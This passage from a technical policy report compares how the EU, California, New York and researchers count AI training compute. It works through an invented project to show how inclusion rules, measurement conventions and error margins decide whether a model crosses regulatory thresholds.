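The developer has to commit to every variant and score it, or it could leave out the strongest one. Even if the strongest variant is correctly identified, it may be the wrong one for a safety claim. A variant without safeguards can be more dangerous than one with a higher benchmark score, and a weaker variant may have far more users. The Forum lets developers report such variants as well. A compute claim can reasonably be based on the variant with the highest compute in each period, but a claim about safeguards should name each variant it covers.

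The boundary between a model and a system also affects the compute total. If a developer has trained components together, even partially, the Forum treats them as one model and counts the compute used for all of them. A chat model and a separately trained safety filter that work side by side remain two models in one system. Suppose training two components took 60 and 50 units of compute, and the limit per model is 100. As separate models, both are below the limit. After brief joint training, they are one model with at least 110 units. A developer close to the limit therefore has a reason to avoid joint training and connect the components with ordinary software.

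For models that handle several kinds of data, Erben and colleagues would instead add up the compute of separately trained components, even if the developer combines them only after training. For a language model connected to an image model, the Forum's rule can give a total of 60 and theirs 110. The Forum's rule is easier to check from training records, but a claim about what a product can do should cover the whole system because users interact with all the components together.

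### Where a training run starts and ends

A training run can be defined as all the weight updates between two committed checkpoints. This fixes both ends of the run, so pauses and changes of machine make no difference. Engineers often call each job they submit to a cluster a run, but that usage is too loose for a claim because a job may stop for a hardware fault and resume the next day.

Training in stages counts as a series of runs, each starting from the checkpoint where the previous one ended. A developer could easily divide a large run into small ones, so a compute limit should apply to the whole series, back to the random starting weights. The Commission's definition of the lifecycle excludes smaller experiments done before the large pre-training run, but their compute may still count, depending on the inclusion rule.

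Erben and colleagues describe a possible shift from separate training runs to persistent training, in which compute accumulates over long periods without a clear start or end. Suppose a model has used 7 × 10^24 FLOP and its developer adds 10^24 each month. If each month counts as a separate run, every monthly run is far below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even though the model's total compute passes it in the fourth month. A claim about such a model has to name a cut-off, for example "all updates up to the checkpoint committed on 30 June", and the developer has to prove the claim again for the next cut-off.

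Continuous training also makes it unclear when a developer should give notice of crossing a threshold. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to keep monitoring for the rest of the lifecycle. For persistent training, Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty to notify should begin when the provider commits to a training programme it expects to exceed the threshold within a set time.

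Merged models have more than one parent. A developer might take a base model that took 60 units of compute to train, train three specialised copies with 10 more units each, and average their weights. Adding up the total compute behind each copy gives 210 units, because it counts the base three times. Erben and colleagues would count the shared work once and each copy's own training in full, which gives 90. The claim should count every run that leads to the final checkpoint exactly once. The register described above supports this if a merged checkpoint can list several parents. Two unrelated parents that took 60 units each would give 120 under the same rule, although Erben and colleagues note that merging does not raise capabilities in proportion.

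### Who counts as the developer

The Commission treats a modification differently depending on who made it, so defining a model requires defining a developer. Suppose company X trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and company Y continues with 2.5 × 10^24. If they count as one developer, their total of 1.15 × 10^25 exceeds the European threshold. If they are separate developers, X's model stays below the threshold, and Y's compute, at about 28% of X's, fails the one-third test. The Commission would decide case by case whether Y acted on X's behalf, and considers control over the weights an important factor, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's interface. Somebody therefore has to decide whether X and Y are one developer before either company proves anything about the model.

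Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, treat legal entities in a formal partnership as a single developer, to stop partners from dividing a project between them. They would exempt free, openly available resources that a developer obtains from others, because such resources are often hard to trace and anyone can use them. A developer could exploit this exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then building on it as if someone else had made it. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released openly within, for example, the six months before development began, although a developer could avoid this by waiting longer.

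Laws also differ on the role of a company that commissions a model. If company A has company B train a model and A then sells it, the Commission regards A as the provider. According to Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act explained 2026*, SB 53 defines a frontier developer as any entity that trained a frontier model or initiated its training, which appears to cover both companies. The claim "B is not responsible for any frontier model" could then be true under the Commission's approach but false under SB 53. In California, affiliates matter mainly because their revenue counts toward a separate test of whether a developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million. For a consortium, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but sometimes the consortium itself.

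A claim about one model should cover every entity that trained part of it, ordered the training or supplied unpublished weights under an agreement. A claim that a company did not do something should also cover all its affiliates, since any of them could have done it. In both cases the developer can publish the list of legal entities as an input to the proof and have each one sign. The proof does not show that the list is complete, so the verifier has to compare it with company registers and audited accounts.

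### Claims that something did not happen

The developer's own records cannot establish a claim such as "We carried out no other large training run", but the parties can narrow the claim to specific chips at specific sites between two dates.

Inside the boundary, the developer accounts for every chip in every hour. The relation requires that

- each registered chip has exactly one record for each hour of the period, and
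- each record names a declared job or is marked idle.

For 1,000 chips over 30 days, this means 720,000 records. A developer that leaves out 30,000 chip-hours cannot produce a valid proof, because the missing entries break the first condition. But a developer can still falsify entries by writing "idle" or "serving customers" for hours spent on training. Catching this requires evidence that the developer does not control, such as network observation.

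Cankaya separates capturing this evidence from evaluating it. Monitors at the site issue signed hashes while the chips are working, and the developer stores the full data. The verifier later picks records at random, and the developer must submit them to a secure environment for checking. Since the hashes already exist, the developer cannot rewrite the selected records, and a monitor that stops reporting leaves a visible gap. One of Cankaya's sample rules would also require developers to register commitments to all checkpoints and their intermediate training data with at least one independent body. Weights missing from that register would reveal an undeclared run if they later leaked or appeared in a product, but not if they stayed inside the company.

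Erben and colleagues list several ways to find chips that the developer never registered: identity checks on large cloud customers, disclosure of large chip sales, a map of known clusters and satellite images. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. All of these methods have gaps. A developer can divide its work among several cloud companies, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, beyond the easy reach of European regulators.

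A register of clusters also needs a minimum size that fits the claim. If T is the compute threshold, u the share of peak speed that training achieves and d the length of the period in seconds, one cluster can reach the threshold if its peak speed P satisfies

P ≥ T / (u · d)

The revoked United States executive order required companies to report clusters above 10^20 FLOP per second. A cluster just under that threshold would pass 10^25 FLOP in less than two days at 60% of peak speed, the top of the usual range given by Erben and colleagues. To support the claim that no single cluster passed 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, the register would have to include every cluster above about 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or roughly 2,200 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If a developer can spread one run evenly over ten sites, the register would have to include sites with as few as about 220 chips.

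## Deciding which computation counts as training

Once the parties have fixed which model a claim is about, they still have to decide which of the developer's jobs count towards its compute total. Some jobs update the weights, while others write training data, score answers, try out a recipe or test for dangerous abilities. An inclusion rule gives each activity a weight w of 1 if it counts and 0 if it does not. If the developer spent c₁ on the first activity, c₂ on the second and so on, the total is

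F = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

A circuit can compute this sum for any choice of weights, so there is no cryptographic reason to prefer one rule to another. The published rules use different weights, and the differences are large enough to change whether a model exceeds a legal threshold.

### An invented project

Suppose a developer trains a model with P = 4 × 10^11 parameters on D = 3.5 × 10^13 tokens. The compute for this is commonly approximated as 6PD, because each token takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, and about four in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights. The main run therefore takes about 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

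The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, known as activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so the developer discards and recomputes them. Repeating the forward pass for every token adds 2PD, or 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The developer also owns a larger, unreleased model. The developer distilled the smaller model from this teacher, using private training data that the teacher generated. The full account of the computation, in units of 10^24 FLOP, is as follows.

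| Activity | Compute |
|---|---|
| Pre-training (main run) | 84 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 10 |
| Writing private synthetic data, including rejected samples | 8 |
| A branch of pre-training that the developer abandoned | 15 |
| Recomputing activations | 28 |
| Training the teacher | 200 |

### The published rules

The most detailed official rule is in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also contain the one-third test for modified models. For models near or above the systemic-risk threshold, providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The annex lists exceptions, which may change as the technology evolves.

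The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute sets out a few principles that industry experts agreed on, two of which each exclude an activity from the count. Casper and colleagues, writing partly in reply, would count everything a developer spends on a project except open resources obtained free from others and work done only to reduce risks to society.

Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, count a computation as training if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

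California's SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations towards its threshold of 10^26. It lists only the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Under the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, a model was a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. A model distilled from such a model also qualified if its own compute cost more than $5 million. An amendment in March 2026 brought the Act much closer to California's law.

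In the table below, "no rule" means that the text does not address the activity.

| Activity | European Commission, cumulative total | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, by implication | Counts | Counts | Counts | Not itemised |
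| Private synthetic data, kept | Counts | No rule | Counts | Out if reusable | No rule | No rule |
| Private synthetic data, discarded | Counts, unless the whole experiment failed | No rule | Counts | Out | No rule | No rule |
| Discarded branches | Not named; out if only people learned from them | Out | Counts | Out | No rule | No rule |
| Recomputed activations | Out | Out | Counts | Not in its measuring guide | No rule | No rule |
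| Training a reward model | Out | No rule | Counts | Out, unless trained jointly with the main model | No rule | No rule |
| Training a distillation teacher | Out | No rule | Counts | Out | No rule | Not added, but a separate test applies |
| Safety testing | Out | No rule | Out if it only reduces risk | Out, under its general rule | No rule | No rule |
| Safety training, such as teaching refusals | Counts | Counts, by implication | Out if it adds no capability | Counts | Counts, as fine-tuning | Not itemised |

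### The totals

The next table applies these rules to the invented project, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or 100 units. The sum for each text excludes any activity the text has no rule for.

| Rule | Sum | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, weight updates only | 84 + 10 | 94 | No |
| European Commission, cumulative total | 84 + 10 + 8 | 102 | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | 84 + 10 | 94 | No |
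| Erben and colleagues | 84 + 10 | 94 | No |
| SB 53 | 84 + 10 | 94 | No |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 84 + 10 | 94 | No, but the distillation clause applies |
| Casper and colleagues | 84 + 10 + 8 + 15 + 28 + 200 | 345 | Yes |

The same accurate records can therefore put a developer below the limit under some rules and at more than three times the limit under another. The largest total is 345/94, or about 3.7, times the smallest. By the test for claims that need a common definition, the choice of rule determines whether a similar project is below the limit if its smallest total lies between about 27 and 100 units. The teacher accounts for 200 of the 251 units that separate the largest and smallest totals. Without it, the ratio falls to about 1.5.

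The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. The invented model's main run alone used more than eight times that much, so the model is above the threshold under every rule. The choice of rule would matter for a project one-tenth the size, which would total 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP if only weight updates count and 1.02 × 10^25 under the cumulative rule.

It could also matter for the larger project. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26, because the present one captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must adjust the figure when technological developments make this necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that reviewing the threshold is among the Commission's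 priorities for the year. A claim should therefore state the number it tests, since the meaning of "below the EU threshold" could change after the developer publishes the proof.

### Two meanings of "training compute" in the European guidelines

The first two rows of totals come from the same document. For a model without systemic risk, the European Commission defines training compute as the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, and for models that do, it uses the cumulative total, which also covers activities such as writing private training data.

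The narrow meaning saves smaller developers some bookkeeping. It applies, for example, to the indicative criterion of 10^23 FLOP for classifying a model as general-purpose. A developer that used 9 × 10^22 FLOP on weight updates and 3 × 10^22 on generating private data would be below that threshold, although the total exceeds it.

Switching between the meanings can change the result of the one-third test for companies that modify other developers' models, even when the original training runs are equally large. Suppose the original took 6 × 10^24 FLOP in weight updates and 3 × 10^24 in private synthetic data. Its cumulative total of 9 × 10^24 is below the systemic-risk threshold, so the narrow meaning applies and the modifier's limit is a third of 6 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24. If the original developer had instead used 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the data, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25. The original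 would then be presumed to carry systemic risk, so the wider meaning would apply and the limit would be 3.5 × 10^24. A modification that uses 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds the limit in the first case but not in the second. A proof of the one-third test therefore has to state both the original's compute and which meaning was used to count it.

Reinforcement learning makes the narrow meaning hard to apply. The model makes many attempts at a task, and a grader scores them before the developer updates the weights. The annex gives no example that settles whether the attempts contribute "directly". AlphaGo Zero is an extreme case. DeepMind trained this program entirely on games of Go against itself, and it searched through possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and the training on that move about 10^11, so a rule that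 counted only the updates would capture about 0.2% of the total. The search counts as training under their second question, because the program's current skill determined which positions it produced, and those positions would have been much less useful for training a different program. A definition of "weight updates" for a proof should explicitly include such attempts.

### Training data written by a model

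Recital 111 of the AI Act, in the explanatory text before the articles, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward the cumulative total. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer rejected. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer could not have selected those 10 without the other 90. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, since a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

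Erben and colleagues would not count the computation used to generate reusable synthetic data as training. A developer can use the same data for many models, just as it can with text written by people, and an auditor examining a dataset will struggle to tell which parts a model wrote, let alone which model. Erben and colleagues also want to treat companies that generate their own data the same as companies that buy it. They concede that the recital suggests counting this computation.

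Casper and colleagues count model-generated data because developers can choose how much of it to use. A developer could stay under a compute threshold by hiring writers, which is expensive but takes no computation, or under a cost threshold by generating text with a model, which is cheap but takes a lot of computation. Casper and colleagues propose separate thresholds for compute and cost, either of which would trigger the rules.

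For a claim about capability, the case for counting the compute used to prepare private data is stronger, because otherwise a developer could move work from the training run into data preparation, and the model would be more capable than its compute total suggests. The argument about bought data has some force, but the Commission's wording does not exempt such data. Buying the data only makes it harder to find out how much compute was used to produce it.

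The European rule still leaves two boundaries that a developer near a threshold could exploit. One is between published and unpublished data. If the invented developer put its synthetic data online, the data would count as publicly accessible and the cumulative total would drop from 102 to 94. Casper and colleagues suggest a six-month rule for a developer's own open releases, and applying it to datasets as well would remove most of the benefit of publishing.

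The definition must also distinguish rejected samples, which count, from failed experiments, which do not. Suppose the developer used 5 of the 8 units on an early set of instructions, threw away all the output, and used the other 3 on the instructions it finally kept. If the early work was part of one effort to produce the data, the total is 102. If it was a separate experiment that failed, the total is 97, and the model is below 10^26. The definition could group samples together when the same model produced them from the same instructions. The early work would then be separate, and a checker could confirm this from the generation records.

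### Teachers and reward models

The argument for counting a teacher's compute is that it helped make the student capable. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of R1, a stronger model from which V3 had partly learned. Casper and colleagues expect developers to move more of their spending into whatever the rules exempt. In the invented project, the European rule counts the 8 units the teacher used to write the data but not the 200 used to train the teacher. The European Commission confirms this treatment in its published answers to companies' questions.

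In practice, it is hard to attribute a teacher's training compute to its students. If the developer uses its teacher for ten students and adds the teacher's 200 units to each, the students' totals will together include 2,000 units for work that took 200. Dividing the 200 units by ten avoids this, but each student's total then changes whenever the developer trains another. Compute can also be counted twice when teacher and student share an ancestor. DeepSeek built R1 on the base weights of V3, so a rule that adds a teacher's whole history to its student's would count that base twice. Erben and colleagues consider the full history of helper models but see no reliable way to convert the quality those models add into a share of compute. When the teacher belongs to another company that sells access to it, the student's developer will rarely know the teacher's training compute, although Casper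 and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate in such cases.

Leaving teachers out of the count would do less harm if the rules applied to every large teacher. In Europe, whether they apply depends on whether the developer has placed the teacher on the market. The European Commission considers internal use to count as placing a model on the market at least when the use is essential for providing a product or service to others in the Union, or when it affects people's rights there. The Commission does not say whether this includes generating training data for a commercial model. If it does not, a developer could keep a teacher of any size in-house and sell only its students, and the rules would not apply to the teacher.

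The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act avoided the attribution problem by not adding the teacher's compute to the student's. A student counted as a frontier model if its teacher was one and the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. At an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and $2 per chip-hour, the invented teacher cost about $280 million to train and its student about $130 million. The student was therefore a frontier model under that version, although its own total was only 94 units. This approach suits a proof well because the developer can prove two separate facts instead of dividing one total among several models.

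Reward models score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train them. Its exception does not mention the compute used to run them, which the general rule would include because the scores shape the final model. Erben and colleagues reach the same result for a helper model whose weights stay fixed. Erben and colleagues also count the compute used to train both models when two models train against each other and each improves the other's training signal.

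Many of these distinctions make little difference to a model's compute total. Erben and colleagues worked through direct preference optimisation for Tülu 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers gathered prompts, collected answers from several models, had another model rate them, and paired useful answers with less useful ones. This work can be reused for other models, so it does not count. Two versions of Tülu, one frozen before this stage and one still in training, then assigned probabilities to those answers, and the results were used to update the second. That computation does count, and it came to about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, against 4 × 10^25 for the original training. Negotiators can settle such small items with a default rule and spend their time on teacher models, synthetic data and abandoned runs.

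### Discarded branches

The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded branches because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues liken them to general research, which also contributes to every later model but is not counted in that model's total. Counting discarded branches would also leave no clear cutoff. If an experiment in 2024 improved a recipe that the developer still uses in 2026, its compute could count toward every model in between.

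Casper and colleagues reply that developers often train several models with different settings and keep the one that performs best. The discarded models are not ancestors of the chosen one, but the developer obtained it by comparing it with them. A developer that ran the pre-training in the invented example five times and kept the best result would spend 420 units, but the Forum's rule would count only 84.

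The European Commission exempts compute that improves capabilities only through lessons learnt by humans, such as exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training technique. It does not explicitly mention discarded branches, but this exemption would cover the hypothetical branch if engineers studied why it failed and then started again. Choosing the best of five runs is harder to classify. It resembles choosing the best 10 of 100 samples, where the Commission counts the compute used for the rejected samples, but the annex does not extend that reasoning to whole runs. If the 15 units count, the project's total rises from 102 to 117.

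A workable rule could count a branch as training if it contributed weights or data to the final model, or if the developer compared it with the final model as a candidate for release. It would exclude a branch that left behind only what people learned from it. The same rule covers a common event in large runs, when training becomes unstable and engineers return to an earlier checkpoint. The discarded steps after that checkpoint would not count, because they supplied nothing to the final weights and were never a candidate for release.

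### Recomputed activations

Recomputation is the clearest case for exclusion from the training total. The Frontier Model Forum points out that it repeats operations instead of storing information and does not make the model more capable. The European Commission also excludes it. If two developers produced identical weights from identical data, a rule that counted recomputation would give a total of 94 units to the developer whose chips had enough memory and 122 units to the one whose chips did not.

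Casper and colleagues would nevertheless count recomputation, because they want totals to reflect the operations the hardware carried out, not those needed in theory. For the same reason, they would count multiplications by zero, which are common in some training methods. Erben and colleagues would count only operations that involve active or non-zero parameters. The hardware-based view helps verification because an inspector who meters the chips will see the recomputed operations along with the rest. It also prevents a developer from explaining away unexplained activity as recomputation. These are reasons to record recomputation and reconcile it with the meter, but they do not justify including it in a figure that is supposed to indicate what a model can do.

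The state laws don't specify whether repeated operations count, and the answer determines whether the invented project falls below the threshold. SB 53 counts the operations the developer used to train the model. The total is 94 units if we interpret that wording by the law's purpose, but 122 if we interpret it literally, because the developer did use the repeated operations. A developer who proves "below 10^26 under SB 53" has chosen the first interpretation and should state that in the claim.

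### Safety work

If every safety test brought a developer closer to a regulatory threshold, some developers would test less. How the rules address this concern depends on whether the work changes the model.

The European Commission does not count purely diagnostic work as training compute. This includes evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. These tests are also excluded under the two questions of Erben and colleagues, since they neither update the weights nor create training inputs. The exemption ends when the developer trains on the results. For example, if a red team's successful attacks are used as examples in the next round of fine-tuning, the compute that produced them has contributed to the model and is no longer purely diagnostic.

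Safety training changes the weights, but proposals disagree about whether to count it. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests or filtering images of child abuse out of the training data. They recognise that developers might present ordinary improvements as safety work, so they would require an auditable justification for each exemption. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting any technique based on its purpose. Safety and capability are often hard to separate, since a method that makes a model safer can also make it more useful.

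Suppose 3 of the 10 units of post-training in the invented project went into teaching refusals. Exempting them from the European total would reduce it from 102 to 99 and bring the model below 10^26. Such an exemption would give the developer a strong reason to describe as much fine-tuning as possible as safety work, and a verifier would have to judge the purpose of each job. A circuit cannot make that judgement, though it can easily check that a job updated the weights.

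Counting safety training places little burden on responsible developers as long as it remains a small share of the total. Parties that want to be sure they don't discourage it could raise the threshold slightly for everyone, which would have the same effect as exempting it without requiring anyone to sort jobs by purpose.

### California and New York

At 200 units, the hypothetical teacher is a frontier model under SB 53 even if the developer never releases it, so the law covers the developer whatever the student's total is. The student's total determines only whether duties that attach to an individual model, such as publishing a transparency report when a new frontier model is deployed, also apply to the student.

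New York's case shows how a claim can lose its meaning when a legislature changes a definition. Under the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, a proof that the student's training took less than 10^26 operations would not have shown that the student was outside the law, because it would not have tested the distillation clause. The same proof would be enough under a definition like California's, which has no separate clause for distilled models. A claim about New York law should therefore give the date of the version it uses and state how it treats a distilled model.

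### Fitting the rule to the threshold

These rules differ partly because they measure different things. The European Commission uses compute as a proxy for what one model can do, so it leaves out work that did not make that model more capable. Casper and colleagues want a total that developers cannot lower by rearranging a project, which is closer to measuring the resources behind the model. A law that selects models for safety evaluation needs the Commission's kind of total, but a treaty that limits how fast companies develop AI would need the other kind, because an abandoned run occupies as many chips as a successful one.

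A threshold chosen for one kind of total cannot simply be applied to the other. For the invented project, a limit of 10^26 would be about 3.7 times as strict under the rule of Casper and colleagues as under the Forum's rule. If negotiators agree on a number first and leave the inclusion rule to a technical committee, that committee will decide much of how strict the limit is.

Parties also need a default for activities that nobody foresaw. Erben and colleagues recommend including them unless a specific exemption applies, since training methods change faster than regulations. They would also allow operations that together make up less than 20% of the total to be left out of detailed tracking, unless the regulator asks for them. They consider the loss tolerable because thresholds work on the scale of orders of magnitude. But a proof gives a yes-or-no answer based on an exact number. If the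 parties combined this allowance with the European list, the invented developer could leave out both post-training and synthetic data, which make up 18 of its 102 units, and prove a total of 84.

For a threshold that serves as a proxy for capability, the European cumulative rule is the best starting point. It already decides most of the disputed items, and providers have to estimate their totals with it anyway. With its gaps filled, an inclusion rule for a proof could read as follows:

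1. Count every operation that updates weights in any run leading to the final checkpoint, whatever its purpose, together with the model's own attempts in reinforcement learning.
2. Count the operations that any model uses to write or score private training data. Include rejected samples if the developer trained on other samples that the same model produced from the same instructions.
3. Count an abandoned branch if it supplied weights or data to the final model or was a candidate for release.
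4. Leave out recomputed activations, and tests whose results the developer did not use for training.
5. State the training compute of every teacher and reward model next to the total, without adding it.
6. Count any activity that this rule does not mention.

Under this rule, the invented developer would report a total of 102 units for the model and 200 for the teacher. A regulator could apply one limit to the model and a separate condition to the teacher, as New York's legislature first intended. The developer would have to label each job when it runs, because a developer that already knew the total could choose labels to fit the limit. The difference between 94 and 102 units is smaller than the 30% error that the European Commission accepts in providers' estimates, so a proof that relies on this rule would need more exact measurements of each item.

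## Measuring compute and computing the total inside a proof

An inclusion rule determines which jobs count, but the developer still has to calculate how much compute each job used. Under the proposed rule, the invented project used 102 units of 10^24 FLOP, just above a threshold of 10^26. Another convention for counting operations would give 51 units for the same jobs, and estimates from the two usual methods often differ by far more than the 2 units that put the project over the threshold. A regulator reading a written report can allow for such differences, but a circuit compares exact numbers, so the parties also have to agree on how to calculate them.

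### What counts as one operation

Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying matrices. The chip computes each entry of the result by repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum. Chips usually do both steps in one instruction, called a multiply-add. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, some sources report the number of multiply-adds, but the database counts each one as two operations to match the way chipmakers usually state speed. The formula 6PD follows the same convention and would become 3PD if each multiply-add counted as one operation.

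The European threshold refers to floating-point operations, which work on numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Under a literal reading, a model trained entirely with integers would have a total of zero. This problem is still hypothetical, since according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, no frontier model has used 8-bit integers for all of its pre-training. However, Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support the method. A claim specification should count both kinds of operation, as SB 53 does.

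Numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each value, is less controversial. Halving the bits typically doubles the operations a chip can do per second. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. They would therefore count all operations equally, as the European Commission and Epoch AI do.

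Erben and colleagues make one exception to this principle, for BitNet, a design that stores each weight in a single bit so that additions replace most multiplications. They calculate from published energy figures that BitNet's operations use about 38 times less energy than 16-bit ones, and they divide the 6 in 6PD by 38 to get 0.16PD. For a model the size of the invented one, this would reduce the main run from 84 units to about 2. But dividing by 38 adjusts for energy use, not the number of operations. If one addition replaces each multiply-add, the count falls by half, to 42 units. A specification that counts all operations equally should use 42.

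### Two ways to estimate the total

The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L is the duration in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip, and U is the share of that speed the training achieved. If the invented developer used 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, for 81 days at 40% utilisation, the result is 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the main run's 84 units.

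The first three inputs are easy to document, although H must match the precision the developer used. U is harder to establish. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60%. Over the wider range, the same chips and days would yield between 42 and 126 units. The choice of U can therefore decide whether a model passes a threshold. In a European Commission example, an image generator is trained for 200,000 chip-hours. With an assumed utilisation of 50%, training takes about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, but at 30% the total would be 6.5 × 10^22, well below it.

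The architecture-based method is the approximation used earlier for the invented project's main run:

C ≈ 6PD

In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, the parameter count P should include only the parameters each token uses. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion per token, so a developer who entered the trillion would overstate the total by a factor of about 31.

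The formula also leaves out part of the attention mechanism, in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones. The missing part grows with the length of the text. In the forward pass it comes to roughly

2 × layers × text length × width

operations per token, where width is the number of values that represent a token inside the model. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Attention adds about 4% to the formula's count for texts of 8,000 tokens, but about two-thirds for texts of 131,000 tokens. Most of Llama's training used the shorter length, and Erben and colleagues put the detailed total at 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, against 3.8 × 10^25 from the simple formula. They consider this difference of about 7% small. Yet the same addition would lift the invented project from 94 units, its total under several of the published rules, to just over 100.

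The definition must specify whether the attention count covers only earlier tokens and when developers may leave attention out. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so on average it uses half the positions in the text. The expression above reflects this, but Epoch AI's formula for an attention layer uses the full length and gives twice as much. The European Commission accepts 6PD, which omits attention, for some models whose number of parameters is much larger than one-twelfth of the text length in tokens. For Llama's longest texts, of 131,000 tokens, one-twelfth is about 11,000, and every language model in use has more parameters than that. The condition makes sense only if it refers to the model's width, and Llama's width of 16,384 is not far above 11,000.

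### When the estimates disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates for which developers had disclosed enough detail. On average the results differed by a factor of about 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators compare the geometric mean with the threshold. If one estimate is a and the other 1.4a, the geometric mean is

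√(a × 1.4a) ≈ 1.18a

which is about 18% from either. The annex to the same study, which contains the model guidance, calls for the harmonic mean instead. For estimates of 85 and 119 units, the geometric mean is 100.6 and the harmonic mean 99.2, so with a threshold of 100 the choice of mean would decide the verdict.

The mean of two estimates is also a poor target for a proof, because if one estimate is correct, averaging it with a worse one moves the result away from the truth. It is better to use one method for the total and keep the other as a check.

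Erben and colleagues favour the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple, applies to any training technique and reveals little about the model. Epoch AI prefers the architecture-based method, which counts operations, whenever it has the information, because hardware estimates typically rest on an assumed utilisation. In a proof, the developer can keep the model's dimensions hidden, so secrecy is no longer a reason to avoid the architecture-based method. That method can also attribute operations to particular activities, as an inclusion rule requires, whereas a meter on a chip that runs two jobs at once cannot separate them.

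The hardware estimate works as a check only if U comes from an independent measurement. Engineers usually calculate utilisation from the number of tokens r that the cluster processes per second:

U = 6P · r / (N · H)

Putting this into the hardware formula gives 6P · r · L, which is 6PD again because r · L is the number of training tokens D. The two estimates then agree automatically, even if the developer misstated P. The European Commission asks for "GPU utilisation" without specifying how to measure it. A reading from the chip's counters would avoid the circularity, but it would include the compute used to recompute activations. In the invented project, this recomputation raises the main run from 84 to 112 units, a ratio of 1.33, so the developer would have to record it separately before comparing the figures.

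Electricity use can provide another independent estimate of compute. A 2026 experiment estimated training FLOP from the power draw and data traffic of two Nvidia V100 chips, with a median error of 10.4% on ordinary workloads and about 25% on the most effective workload designed to mislead it. Such a meter could detect a total that is wrong by a factor of two, but could not distinguish 98 units from 102.

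### Error margins and exact limits

Casper and colleagues agree with the Frontier Model Forum that developers should be allowed some practical approximations. But the published tolerances apply to different things, so a negotiator who compared only the percentages would be misled.

| Tolerance | Proposed or reported by | What it applies to | Effect on a report of 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | European Commission | Overall error of the provider's estimate | The true total may be 70 to 130 |
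| 20% | Erben and colleagues | Minor techniques that developers need not track in detail | Up to 20 units may have no detailed record |
| Factor of 2 | Erben and colleagues, citing earlier work | Largest gap found between the two estimation methods | The other method may give 50 to 200 |
| Factor of 10 | Erben and colleagues | Gap that a regulator should treat as evidence of non-compliance | The other method gives less than 10 or more than 1,000 |

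Erben and colleagues arrived at 20% by rounding up the 18% that remains after taking the geometric mean. This uses a measure of noise, which can raise or lower an estimate, as an allowance for omitted work, which always lowers it. The factor of 10 is far too loose for a verdict near a threshold, since a developer could leave out four-fifths of the computation and stay within that factor.

The European Commission defines its 30% margin as a share of the reported estimate. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. With the same margin and a threshold of 10^26, a reported 8 × 10^25 could mean 1.04 × 10^26. A circuit has no equivalent of "best judgement", the standard the Commission applies to estimates. It checks whether

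F < T

where F is the total and T the threshold, and it accepts 8 × 10^25 without any sign that the figure is uncertain.

The parties could build the margin into the circuit by requiring 1.3 · F < T. If the proof verifies, any developer whose estimate is accurate to within 30% would then be below the threshold. But the effective limit would drop to about 7.7 × 10^25, and a developer who used 8 × 10^25 could not prove compliance.

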